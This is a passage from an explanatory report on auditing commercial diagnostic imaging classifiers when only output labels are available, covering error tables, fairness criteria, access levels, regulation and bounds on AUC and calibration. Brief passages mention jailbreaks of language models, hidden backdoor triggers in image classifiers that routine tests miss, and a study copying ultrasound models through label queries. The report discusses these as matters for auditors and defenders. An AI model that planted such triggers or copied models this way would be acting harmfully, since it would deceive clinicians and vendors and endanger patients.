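# Auditing Medical Image Classifiers from Their Labels Alone

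## What an outside auditor of diagnostic imaging software sees

Diagnostic imaging software takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of the retina, and returns a judgement about disease. Most recent products use machine learning, in which developers train a model on many images with known diagnoses and the model learns the patterns that go with each diagnosis. Hospitals use the software to sort worklists, to support radiologists and, in a few cases, to diagnose without a doctor. An audit is a systematic check of a system against criteria fixed beforehand, such as whether it is as accurate as its vendor (the company that makes or sells it) claims, or whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. Outside auditors can often only submit images and read the answers. How much they can learn this way depends on what information the software discards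 before it returns an answer.

### From pixels to a label

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. A clinic worker photographs each eye twice, and a quality algorithm checks focus, colour balance, exposure and field of view. If the four images pass, separate detectors search them for the typical lesions: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient, and a threshold that the company set before the trial turns this into "detected" or "not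 detected". According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO, 2018), the clinic receives one of two messages: either the software has detected more than mild retinopathy and the clinic should refer the patient to an eye care professional, or the result is negative and the clinic should rescreen in 12 months.

Most classifiers end with much the same steps. The model computes an unbounded number z, called the logit, and a sigmoid function converts it into a confidence score between 0 and 1, s = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The software flags the image if s reaches a threshold t. An auditor who sees only labels cannot tell a confident flag from a marginal one. If t is 0.5, for example, images with scores of 0.98 and 0.62 are both flagged and an image with a score of 0.48 is not, even though 0.48 is much closer to 0.62 than 0.98 is.

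A vendor can also offer several thresholds for the same model. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage flags CT scans with a suspected brain aneurysm. The FDA's (2026) clearance summary gives results on 544 scans, 246 of them with an aneurysm. At the default threshold, the software had a sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it flags) of 87.8% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag) of 91.6%. Each such pair is called an operating point, and Aidoc selected three more. The most specific has a sensitivity of 86.2% and a specificity of 93.6%, which means four more missed aneurysms and six fewer false alarms on the same scans. An auditor's figures therefore describe the model at a particular threshold, and they don't apply if the hospital uses a different threshold.

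### What products put on the screen

BriefCase-Triage sends the radiologist a pop-up notification for a suspect scan, with a small grey preview image that does not mark the finding. It sends no notification for an unsuspicious scan. This is about as little as such software can output, and it is current practice. In May 2026 the FDA cleared a version for blocked brain arteries that works the same way (FDA, 2026).

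EyeArt, a retinopathy product from the American company Eyenuk, gives slightly more information. It reports two results per eye, one for "more than mild" and one for "vision-threatening" disease, and each can be negative, positive or ungradable (FDA, 2023). Together they give a coarse disease grade.

Other products show more than a label. Lunit, which sells chest X-ray software, has a product that locates abnormalities on the image. In routine use at health screening centres, radiologists saw a colour map and a percentage abnormality score, but only where the score exceeded 15%. Lunit (2025) describes a newer version that adds a second AI engine for normal images. If an X-ray shows none of the target findings and scores below a threshold on this engine, the software marks it "normal flagged" and fills in a normal report. Lunit also has a triage product that shows little more than a label.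 According to the clearance text that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, it gives one output for the whole case and does not direct attention to any part of the image.

Allix5, from the American company Clairity, reads a screening mammogram and returns the percentage probability that the woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. Because this score is the product, the FDA (2025) requires evidence of calibration, which means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequency of disease, across the whole range of risks. Nobody can check the calibration of a product that outputs only "flag" or "no flag".

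### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, label-only, the auditor can submit images and see the labels, but not the scores, weights or training data. At the next level, the auditor also sees scores, as probabilities or logits. The auditor can then compute, for example, the AUC, which is the chance that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one and which summarises performance across all possible thresholds. A higher level adds the model's internals, chiefly the weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Each level includes the ones below it, since anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores and the threshold can work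 out the labels.

The colour names for these levels of access are used inconsistently. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses "black-box" for access to decisions only, "gray-box" for scores and "white-box" for logits, even though an auditor with logits has not seen any of the model's parameters. Cen and Alur use "white-box" for access to weights, training procedure and source code. In the broader and more useful sense, black-box access means that the auditor can query the model and see its outputs, with or without scores, but not its internals. Label-only access is the narrowest form of black-box access.

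Documents and training data do not fit neatly on this ladder, since an assessor may read the full technical file and never run the software. Cen and Alur distinguish access to the training data, to the training procedure and to the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights). They find all three insufficient because one dataset, procedure or architecture can lead to many different finished models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. If a group of patients is scarce in the training data, an auditor has grounds for suspicion but no measurement of how the finished model treats them. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, because only a test of the trained model yields evidence about that particular model. They concede that such tests do not show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Vendors have commercial and privacy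 reasons to withhold further access.

### Who does the auditing

Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it and "third-party" if it does not. By that standard, the IDx-DR trial was at best an external check, because the vendor paid for it. However, a contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the vendor away from it until the data were final.

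Among third parties, university researchers and screening programmes often work together. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited the makers of 25 retinopathy systems to run their software on images from a screening programme in North East London, and eight took part. The researchers held the human grades, which the vendors' algorithms could not access. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) reports how the UK National Screening Committee, which was asked to consider such software for the English programme, would weigh the evidence.

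Hospitals audit as buyers. Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand advise them to test a product's accuracy on patients like their own before use and to monitor it afterwards. The societies' joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), adds that opaque models may have to meet a higher standard of empirical evidence, including test data from outside the developer's institution. Regulators' assessors, unlike the other auditors, can demand documents. For products like Allix5, the FDA requires a technical description of the algorithm and results by subgroup. An independent researcher cannot demand these, and is the most likely of these auditors to have labels alone.

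### Counting the errors

To use labels as evidence, an auditor needs a reference standard, meaning a diagnosis to compare them with, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's reading. The comparison fits in a two-by-two table. For example, the table might cover 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No disease | 90 | 810 | 900 |
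| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is 810 out of 900, also 90%. Each uses one row of the table, which covers patients with the same true condition. A doctor who sees a flag needs to know what share of flagged patients are ill, which comes from a column. This is the positive predictive value, and here it is 90 out of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, is 810 out of 820, or nearly 99%.

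Now let the disease be rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, only 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and the same software flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy patients. Of 108 flags, 9 are right, about 8%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested a retinopathy system on 193 patients. It flagged 17, of whom 2 had the disease, so the positive predictive value was only 12%, even though the system caught both diseased patients and correctly cleared 176 of the 191 healthy ones, a specificity of 92%. (Two patients are far too few to estimate sensitivity.) In the IDx-DR trial, the software flagged 173 of 198 diseased participants and 65 of 621 healthy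 ones, so 73% of its flags were correct. But about a quarter of those participants had the disease, partly because the investigators had sought out people at higher risk. At a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives the same software a positive predictive value of about 8%.

An auditor should therefore ask what prevalence a vendor used to calculate any predictive value it reports. In Aidoc's aneurysm study, 45% of the scans were positive, and about 90% of the software's flags must have been correct. The FDA summary gives a positive predictive value of 47.6%, which fits the reported sensitivity and specificity only if the prevalence is roughly 8%. The summary does not state this prevalence, which is presumably an estimate of what hospitals see.

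Sensitivity and specificity change less from one setting to another than predictive values do, but they are not fixed properties of the software. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% in the trial, while an almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a stricter reference standard, which used stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and partly to images taken by clinic staff with four hours of training.

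Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how an audit counts images the software cannot grade. IDx-DR gave an "insufficient quality" result for 33 participants who had a reference diagnosis, 10 of whom were diseased, and the 87% sensitivity figure excludes them. Counting the 10 as missed lowers sensitivity to 83%. Counting all 33 as flagged, on the view that an unreadable eye needs a specialist anyway, raises sensitivity to 88% but lowers specificity from 90% to 86%, because 23 of them were healthy. Rudnicka and colleagues also counted unreadable images as flagged, defining a "positive" to include signs of retinopathy, unassessable images and technical failures. For EyeArt, the FDA summary reports a best case, in which every unreadable image counts as a correct answer, and a worst case, in which every one counts as an error. Neither convention is wrong, but audits that use different ones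 are not comparable.

### Errors by group

An auditor can compute the usual measures of fairness by drawing up the same table separately for two groups of patients. Pitsiorlas and colleagues define two of these measures formally. Statistical parity requires equal flag rates. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the software flags a patient from group A or group B, the gap is |p_A − p_B|. Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, and its gap is |q_A − q_B|, where q_A and q_B are the same probabilities among diseased patients only. Software complies if the gap is no larger than a tolerance δ set by the regulator or auditor.

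The two criteria can disagree completely. Here are two ways the 1,000 patients might divide into groups of 500, with the same totals as before.

| | Diseased, of whom flagged | Healthy, of whom flagged | Flag rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal detection, group A | 60, 57 | 440, 33 | 18% | 95% |
| Unequal detection, group B | 40, 33 | 460, 57 | 18% | 82.5% |
| Unequal disease, group A | 80, 72 | 420, 42 | 22.8% | 90% |
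| Unequal disease, group B | 20, 18 | 480, 48 | 13.2% | 90% |

Under unequal detection, the flag rates match exactly, so statistical parity holds, but the software is more than three times as likely to miss a diseased patient in group B as in group A. Under unequal disease, equal opportunity holds, but the flag rates differ by 9.6 percentage points because disease is more common in group A. An audit of statistical parity with a tolerance of 5 percentage points would pass the software that misses diseased patients more often in group B and fail the software that flags diseased patients at the same rate in both groups.

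Statistical parity makes more sense for decisions such as credit approval, the example Pitsiorlas and colleagues use, where a positive answer is itself a benefit, whereas a flag on a scan benefits only someone who is ill. Statistical parity is practical for an auditor because comparing flag rates requires only labels and group membership, not a reference standard. Equal opportunity requires a confirmed diagnosis and does not measure false alarms, which under unequal detection affect 7.5% of healthy people in group A and 12.4% in group B.

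### How often, for whom, and why

An auditor may want to know how often the software errs, in which patient groups it errs, or why. Labels and a reference standard are enough to estimate how often it errs. To compare errors across groups, the auditor must also know which group each patient belongs to and have enough diseased patients in each.

It is harder to tell why the software errs, because different causes can produce the same numbers in the table. Brady and colleagues list several sources of bias, including training data that do not represent the patients, other illnesses that confuse the model, and subtle differences between scanning techniques. Any of them could produce the 82.5% in group B. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, specificity was higher in participants over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues thought this was because a membrane on the retina often reflects light strongly in younger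 people, and the software can mistake the reflection for fatty deposits. They could propose this because they knew that the software contains a detector for such deposits. An auditor with only the labels could have found the age difference, but would have had to guess that the membrane was the cause and then look for images to test the guess.

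## Why outside auditors often receive only labels

Auditors who receive only labels have to guess at causes. Most products also compute a score, so there is no technical reason to withhold it, but the vendor decides whether to share it and has commercial and legal reasons not to. Some regulators can require more than labels, but hospitals and universities mostly have to accept what the vendor sells or publishes.

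### Trade secrets, privacy and copying

Diagnostic models are expensive to build, but anyone who obtained the weights could run the product without having paid for the images, the expert diagnoses or the training. Cen and Alur describe trade secrets as a key concern for companies, which therefore limit and closely control auditors' access. Companies have also lobbied for such limits. In 2021, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this claim unsubstantiated. An auditor who has the code can still run the tests needed to measure sensitivity, so the extra access can only help.

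Secrecy makes it harder for customers to find a model's flaws. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) discusses a proprietary model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from patients' records. Hospitals could not inspect the algorithm. In a test at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients. One of its inputs was whether a clinician had ordered antibiotics, so it was partly picking up infections that clinicians already suspected. The hospital could calculate the miss rate from the model's outputs, but a table of errors would not have shown that the model used antibiotic orders.

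Privacy is a good reason to withhold training data, which for medical software consists largely of confidential patient images. Cen and Alur point out that in the EU even regulators may handle personal data only when doing so is necessary and proportionate. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold scores, because the score for an image the auditor submitted reveals little about any other patient.

Copying is a less obvious risk, since it requires no access to the internals. A competitor can submit many images, record the answers and train a second model to imitate them, without paying experts to label the images. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tried this on two ultrasound classifiers, using labels alone and at most 5,000 queries for each. One of the two sorts gallbladder images into normal, benign and malignant.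 The original was 90% accurate and the best copy 77%. The copy's sensitivity to cancer was close to the original's (90% against 93%), but its specificity was lower (76% against 90%), so it raised more than twice as many false alarms.

Restricting users to labels therefore does not prevent copying. Raj and colleagues also tried three defences that distort a model's outputs. None worked against every copying method, and when one made the copy less accurate, it usually made the original less accurate too. Still, a copy with that many false alarms would be a weak competitor to the original. Both originals were research models, and a commercial model trained on far more images might be harder to copy.

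Scores would probably make copying easier, because a score carries more information than a label. But many audits need far fewer than 5,000 queries. The Aidoc aneurysm study used 544 scans, and the main analysis of the IDx-DR trial covered 819 participants. A vendor could give an auditor scores for that many images at modest risk. Casper and colleagues also describe safeguards for deeper access. Auditors can analyse a model through an interface that does not let them copy its weights, or work in a secure research facility, under contracts like those for audits in other industries. With these controls, the risk of copying hardly justifies refusing an auditor rather than supervising one.

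### What regulators can demand

In the European Union, software that supports diagnosis generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the notified body examines the vendor's technical documentation. National authorities can demand documents, inspect the vendor's premises and, where justified, require samples of a device or access to it. The regulation has no clause specifically about training data or model weights.

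The AI Act of 2024 does have such clauses, but they let official assessors look inside the model only as a last resort. The Act classes medical software as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. The notified body sees the documentation and, where its task requires it, all the data the vendor used for training and testing. If the vendor's own tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run tests itself. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after exhausting all other reasonable means. Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, also start with documents and datasets, and can demand source code only if these prove insufficient.

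The requirements these powers serve do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the date for high-risk devices to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A product on the market before then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, even if the vendor keeps selling new copies. A chest X-ray product launched in 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. The recital on this exemption does not define a significant change, which matters for software that vendors retrain. The amendment also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already protects patients equally well, so that the Act's requirements can be reduced there.

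Assessors also lack agreed technical standards to test against. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The law may change again before it takes effect. The European Parliament plans to vote in December 2026 on simplifying the rules for medical devices, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn fees from assessments, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the July amendment set a precedent by moving machinery to a list of products to which most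 of the Act, including its access clauses, does not directly apply.

In the United States, the FDA has the most leverage before clearance, when it can hold up an application until the company supplies the information it wants. After clearance, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA investigators inspect premises and records. Federal law forbids the agency to disclose trade secrets, so outsiders see only a summary, such as the one for BriefCase-Triage. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces device law, and the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 provides for information notices that oblige a company to hand over information or records. These powers apply only if the product counts as a medical device. Gichoya and colleagues note that Epic's sepsis model bypassed regulatory oversight because the company had packaged it as decision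 support.

### What hospitals and universities can ask for

A university has none of these powers. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to some data and systems of very large online platforms, as Cen and Alur mention. The AI Act contains no such right for researchers who study medical software, so they need consent from the vendor, which may decline, or help from a hospital that already has the product.

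A hospital is better placed because it has the running software, the images and eventually the diagnoses. Once the AI Act's requirements apply, the vendor will also have to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. But the hospital has no right to the weights or the training data. The Act requires a vendor to give documentation and technical access for testing to anyone who takes over legal responsibility for the system, for example by substantially modifying it. This rule does not cover a customer who only wants to check the product.

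To test for fairness, a hospital must also know which group each patient belongs to. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows organisations that use an AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but does not require them to look for it. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must not share it with anyone else and must delete it afterwards. A hospital can therefore use this rule to run its own audit, but not to send patients' ethnicity to a university that would run the audit for it. The university would need another legal basis.

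The licence may also restrict audits. Some makers of database software forbid customers to publish performance comparisons without permission, under terms known as DeWitt clauses after the computer scientist whose benchmarks Oracle objected to in the 1980s. Contracts between imaging vendors and hospitals are generally confidential, so it is hard to say how many contain something similar. A hospital that plans an audit should agree on the terms for testing before it buys, including whether it may submit old images in bulk and whether outside researchers may see the results. A vendor worried about copying can allow testing but forbid customers to train other models on the software's answers.

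### What vendors disclose instead

Outsiders who cannot test a product can still read the studies of it. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 peer-reviewed validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products for *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. They checked whether each study reported patient numbers by sex, age group and race or ethnicity, and whether it reported the product's performance in each group.

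| | Studies that gave group sizes | Studies that also gave performance by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 (81%) | 59 |
| Age group | 79 of 545 (14%) | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 (8%) | 8 |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies, such as those of the breast or prostate, where comparing men and women does not apply. Overall, 77 studies covering 52 products gave both group sizes and results for at least one characteristic. No study in the collection gave both for any of the other 200 products.

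Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group. Walston and colleagues also found no evidence that vendor sponsorship made a difference, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. If the gaps were mainly due to vendors hiding bad results, independent studies should have reported results by group more often.

The gaps matter because an overall figure can conceal a very poor result in one group. In the worst case, all the patients whom the software misses belong to the same group. If x is that group's share of the diseased patients, then:

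lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / x

Walston and colleagues apply this to Lunit's chest X-ray product, Insight CXR, which had an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where women made up 47% of patients. With that average, sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. This calculation uses women's share of all patients, so it is correct only if the disease is equally common in both sexes. For a group with a share of 14%, which was typical for Asian patients, overall sensitivity could be 86% even if the software missed every diseased patient in the group. These are arithmetical limits, not evidence that any product performs this badly. Insight CXR is fairly well documented, as 16 of its 34 studies gave results for some subgroup.

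The review covers journals, not the vendors' own files. Regulators do not require vendors to publish the evidence they submit, so the FDA or a notified body may hold subgroup results that nobody else has seen. The evidence behind past clearances looked thin. Gichoya and colleagues cite an older review of 151 imaging products that the FDA had cleared by November 2021. Vendors had validated only 64% of them with clinical data, and only 4% had information on patient demographics. The two reviews cannot establish a trend, because the older one counts products and the newer one mostly counts studies.

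Data on race and ethnicity will be the hardest to obtain. Some countries prohibit collecting them. Gichoya and colleagues also cite a review of 23 chest X-ray datasets, only two of which reported race or ethnicity, so auditors often can't fill the gap with existing images.

### The dispute over black-box access

Researchers disagree about whether auditors can do a proper job with so little access. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They want auditors to have access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditor had, since a clean result means less if the auditor could see only outputs. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the necessary minimum and argue that any further access should depend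 on the hypothesis being tested. Both papers classify output probabilities as grey-box access, so for an image classifier their "black-box" access comes close to labels alone.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors cannot try every possible input and have to guess which ones matter, so they miss failures that typical test sets do not trigger. One of their examples is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its restrictions. That example does not apply to a retinopathy classifier, which takes no instructions. The classifier's inputs also come from a definable population, the patients who attend a clinic, so a random sample of them gives a sound estimate of the error rate no matter how many other images are possible. The argument does hold for rare failures. An image classifier can contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its answer, or it can fail on images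 from an unusual scanner, and testing it on a few hundred ordinary patients will probably not expose either fault.

Black-box auditors also cannot test the parts of a system separately, whether it is imaging software or a chatbot. In IDx-DR, for example, a missed case could come from the quality filter, a lesion detector or the final threshold, and the auditor cannot tell which. This is a serious obstacle to repairing the product, but it matters less for checking whether patients get the right answer, because that depends on all the parts together.

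Casper and colleagues also object that results depend on the inputs an auditor picks, that developers who know the test can tune a model to pass it, and that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. These objections all apply to image classifiers. As in the earlier example, software that detects disease unequally can pass a test of statistical parity. Only their objection that prompts have misled researchers about what language models can do doesn't apply to a product that takes only an image as input.

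Some of the arguments for access to the weights apply to image classifiers. With the weights, an auditor can search efficiently for small changes to an image that flip the answer, and can study which internal features drive a decision. Casper and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further, to reveal dormant harmful abilities. This mainly concerns general-purpose models, since a classifier with two possible answers has few abilities that could lie dormant. The nearest equivalent in a classifier is information about who the patient is, such as their race. Gichoya and colleagues report that models can predict self-reported race from chest X-rays. An auditor with the weights could check whether a diagnostic model encodes race internally, though this alone would not show that the model uses race to make a diagnosis.

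Cen and Alur's argument depends much less on the type of model. A black-box test requires no knowledge of how a product works, so an auditor can apply the same test to competing products and repeat it after an update. It is also comparatively cheap, and the auditor can run it before deployment on kinds of cases that have not yet come up in practice. To decide on further access, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption (the null hypothesis) and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Labels and a reference standard are enough to test whether sensitivity reaches 87%. Testing whether stated probabilities are calibrated requires scores, and testing whether the developer kept the test patients out of the training data requires the developer's records.

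Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If an auditor has to prove that software is unfair, the vendor gains by withholding access, because the software is presumed fair unless the auditor's evidence is strong enough. A vendor that has to prove its software is fair has a reason to share access instead. The FDA puts the burden on the vendor when it demands subgroup results from products like Allix5.

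Cen and Alur partly agree with Casper and colleagues, accepting that black-box access is not sufficient in every context and that auditors often need to supplement it, for example with probabilities. They mainly disagree about how far auditors can know in advance what to look for. A hypothesis test checks a particular suspicion, whereas Casper and colleagues worry about failures that nobody has thought to suspect. With a narrow image classifier, the most important questions are how often it errs and in which patients. Auditors know these questions from the start and can answer them from labels if they have enough confirmed diagnoses. For the causes of errors, the sepsis model suggests asking for documentation before weights, since a list of the model's inputs would have been enough to raise concern about antibiotics.

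## What labels reveal about accuracy and fairness, and what they cannot

With images from an unlimited number of patients with confirmed diagnoses, an auditor could answer some questions exactly, without sampling error. Other questions would remain open because a label records only which side of the threshold a score falls on.

### What the two-by-two table settles

For each patient the auditor has a label, a diagnosis and, in a fairness audit, a group. Within a group, label and diagnosis can combine in four ways, and the shares of the four combinations add up to 1. Three numbers therefore describe everything that labels can show about the group's results, and prevalence, sensitivity and specificity are a convenient choice. The predictive values follow from these three. So do the flag rate and the accuracy, which is the share of patients whose label is right:

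flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Overall figures are weighted averages of the group figures, so an auditor needs to know each patient's group to find a poor result that the average hides.

Sameni (2025) points out in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* that only the threshold of a trained classifier can still vary, so for a fixed set of patients it determines the whole confusion matrix. An auditor who has only the labels sees the classifier at a single threshold.

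### What can change without changing a label

If the vendor replaces every score s with g(s), where g is an increasing function and g(t) = t at the threshold t, then g(s) is at least t exactly when s is at least t, so every patient keeps the same label. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.5, the scores 0.98, 0.62 and 0.48 might become 0.70, 0.51 and 0.02, and an auditor who sees only the labels would not notice the change.

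In *Triangles in ROC space*, Macmillan and Creelman (1996) make the same point about psychology experiments in which people answer yes or no. They imagine the two score distributions drawn on a sheet of rubber. Stretching the sheet sideways by different amounts in different places changes the shapes of the distributions but not the share of each that lies beyond the threshold.

Stretching the scores also keeps the patients in the same order, so it doesn't affect the AUC. It does affect calibration, since 0.98 and 0.70 can't both be the right probability for the same patient. The labels don't determine the AUC either, because the vendor could shuffle the scores among the flagged patients, and among the unflagged ones, without moving anyone across the threshold. The labels would stay the same, but the order of the patients, and with it the AUC, could change.

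### How far one operating point limits the AUC

The AUC compares each pair of one diseased and one healthy patient, and these pairs fall into four types at a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80.

| Diseased patient | Healthy patient | Share of pairs | Who scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | Diseased patient |
| Flagged | Flagged | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | Unknown |
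| Not flagged | Not flagged | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 | Unknown |
| Not flagged | Flagged | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | Healthy patient |

The diseased patient certainly scores higher in 72% of pairs and certainly lower in 2%, so the AUC lies between 0.72 and 0.98. Writing se for sensitivity and sp for specificity:

se × sp ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − se)(1 − sp)

Sameni derives these limits from the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold changes. The AUC is the area under this curve. Stein's *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* also uses simple geometry and shows that the limits are tighter for "well-behaved" curves.

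The AUC bounds are wide because they allow for very odd software. An AUC of 0.72 would require every flagged healthy patient to score higher than every flagged diseased patient, and likewise among the unflagged. A more natural assumption is that a higher score never means a lower chance of disease. The ROC curve is then concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right.

A concave curve cannot fall below the straight lines that join its known point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the AUC is at least the area under those lines, (se + sp) / 2, which is 0.85 here. The curve must also stay below some straight line through the known point, and any such line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the plot. If sensitivity and specificity are both at least 50%, the smallest possible triangle has an area of 2(1 − se)(1 − sp), which is 0.04 here, so the AUC is at most 0.96.

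Researchers have long reduced such a range to one figure. Zhang and Mueller (2005), in *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity*, corrected an earlier formula for doing so. Their version, which the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/sigdetinR* reproduces as code, gives 0.905 here, the midpoint of 0.85 and 0.96. An auditor who reports only the midpoint hides most of the uncertainty. Macmillan and Creelman show that older measures of this kind do require assumptions about the scores. They looked at 40 papers that cited these measures, and of the 28 that used them on data, 25 justified the choice by saying that no such assumptions were needed.

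Concavity is an assumption that an auditor can't test from labels alone. It could fail if a model scored patients with one unusual form of a disease lower than most healthy patients. For IDx-DR, the trial's operating point puts the AUC between 0.78 and 0.99 without the assumption and between 0.88 and 0.97 with it. An auditor could use such a range to reject a vendor's claim about the AUC in the same patients, but a claim inside the range could still be false.

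### Calibration without scores

To check calibration, an auditor has to group patients by score and count how many in each group are ill. Labels allow only two groups, flagged and unflagged. The share of flagged patients who are ill is the positive predictive value, and the share of unflagged patients who are ill is one minus the negative predictive value. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 90 of the 180 flagged patients were ill. The labels would be the same whether the software had given all 180 a score of 0.5, which would be right on average, or 0.99, which would greatly exaggerate their risk.

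An auditor who knows the threshold, t, can occasionally use labels to show that scores are not calibrated. If the scores are calibrated, every flagged patient has a probability of disease of at least t, and every unflagged patient has a lower one. The positive predictive value must therefore be at least t, and the share of unflagged patients who are ill must be below t. In the example these figures are 50% and 1.2%, so any threshold from just above 1.2% to 50% is consistent with calibrated scores. At a prevalence of 1%, the same software had a positive predictive value of 8%. If its vendor described the threshold as a 50% probability of disease, the labels would prove that the scores were not calibrated for that clinic.

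An auditor who lacks the model's scores cannot check calibration by comparing predictive values between groups. A model can be perfectly calibrated in two groups and still have different predictive values. For example, if most flagged patients score about 0.9 in one group and about 0.6 in the other, the predictive values would be roughly 90% and 60%.

### What further thresholds would add

An auditor who can change the threshold at will can recover scores from labels alone. The auditor submits an image at a threshold of 0.5, resubmits it at 0.75 if the software flags it or 0.25 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the interval. After seven settings, the auditor knows the score to within a hundredth.

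The vendor usually controls the threshold. *CAD optimal operating point* describes how designers of computer-aided detection software set thresholds for each imaging site in consultation with its radiologists, and lower them where the radiologists will accept more false marks to gain sensitivity. Hospitals could ask for results at several thresholds during that consultation.

Even a few settings help if they are far apart. Suppose the software sorted patients into four grades, and the three cut-offs between them had 68% sensitivity with 95% specificity, 90% with 80%, and 98% with 50%. Only pairs of patients in the same grade would remain undecided, about 10% of the total, so the AUC would lie between 0.86 and 0.96. This range is slightly narrower than the one from assuming concavity, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the curve.

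Adding a second operating point does little to narrow the range of possible AUCs if it is close to the first. Results at the default operating point of Aidoc's aneurysm software are consistent with an AUC from 0.80 to 0.99. Adding results from the most specific of the company's other operating points, which changes the answer for only about ten of 544 scans, raises the lower limit to 0.82 and barely changes the upper limit.

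An auditor can learn more from partial scores than from labels alone. Lunit's product showed radiologists a percentage whenever it exceeded 15%. If that cut-off had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, only pairs in which both patients scored below it would be undecided. That is 8% of all pairs, compared with 26% using labels alone. An auditor could also check calibration above 15%, but not below.

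### A gap that comes from the threshold

Suppose an audit finds a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 in group A, and a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in group B. The software misses diseased patients twice as often in group B, but the labels don't support the conclusion that it is worse at recognising the disease there.

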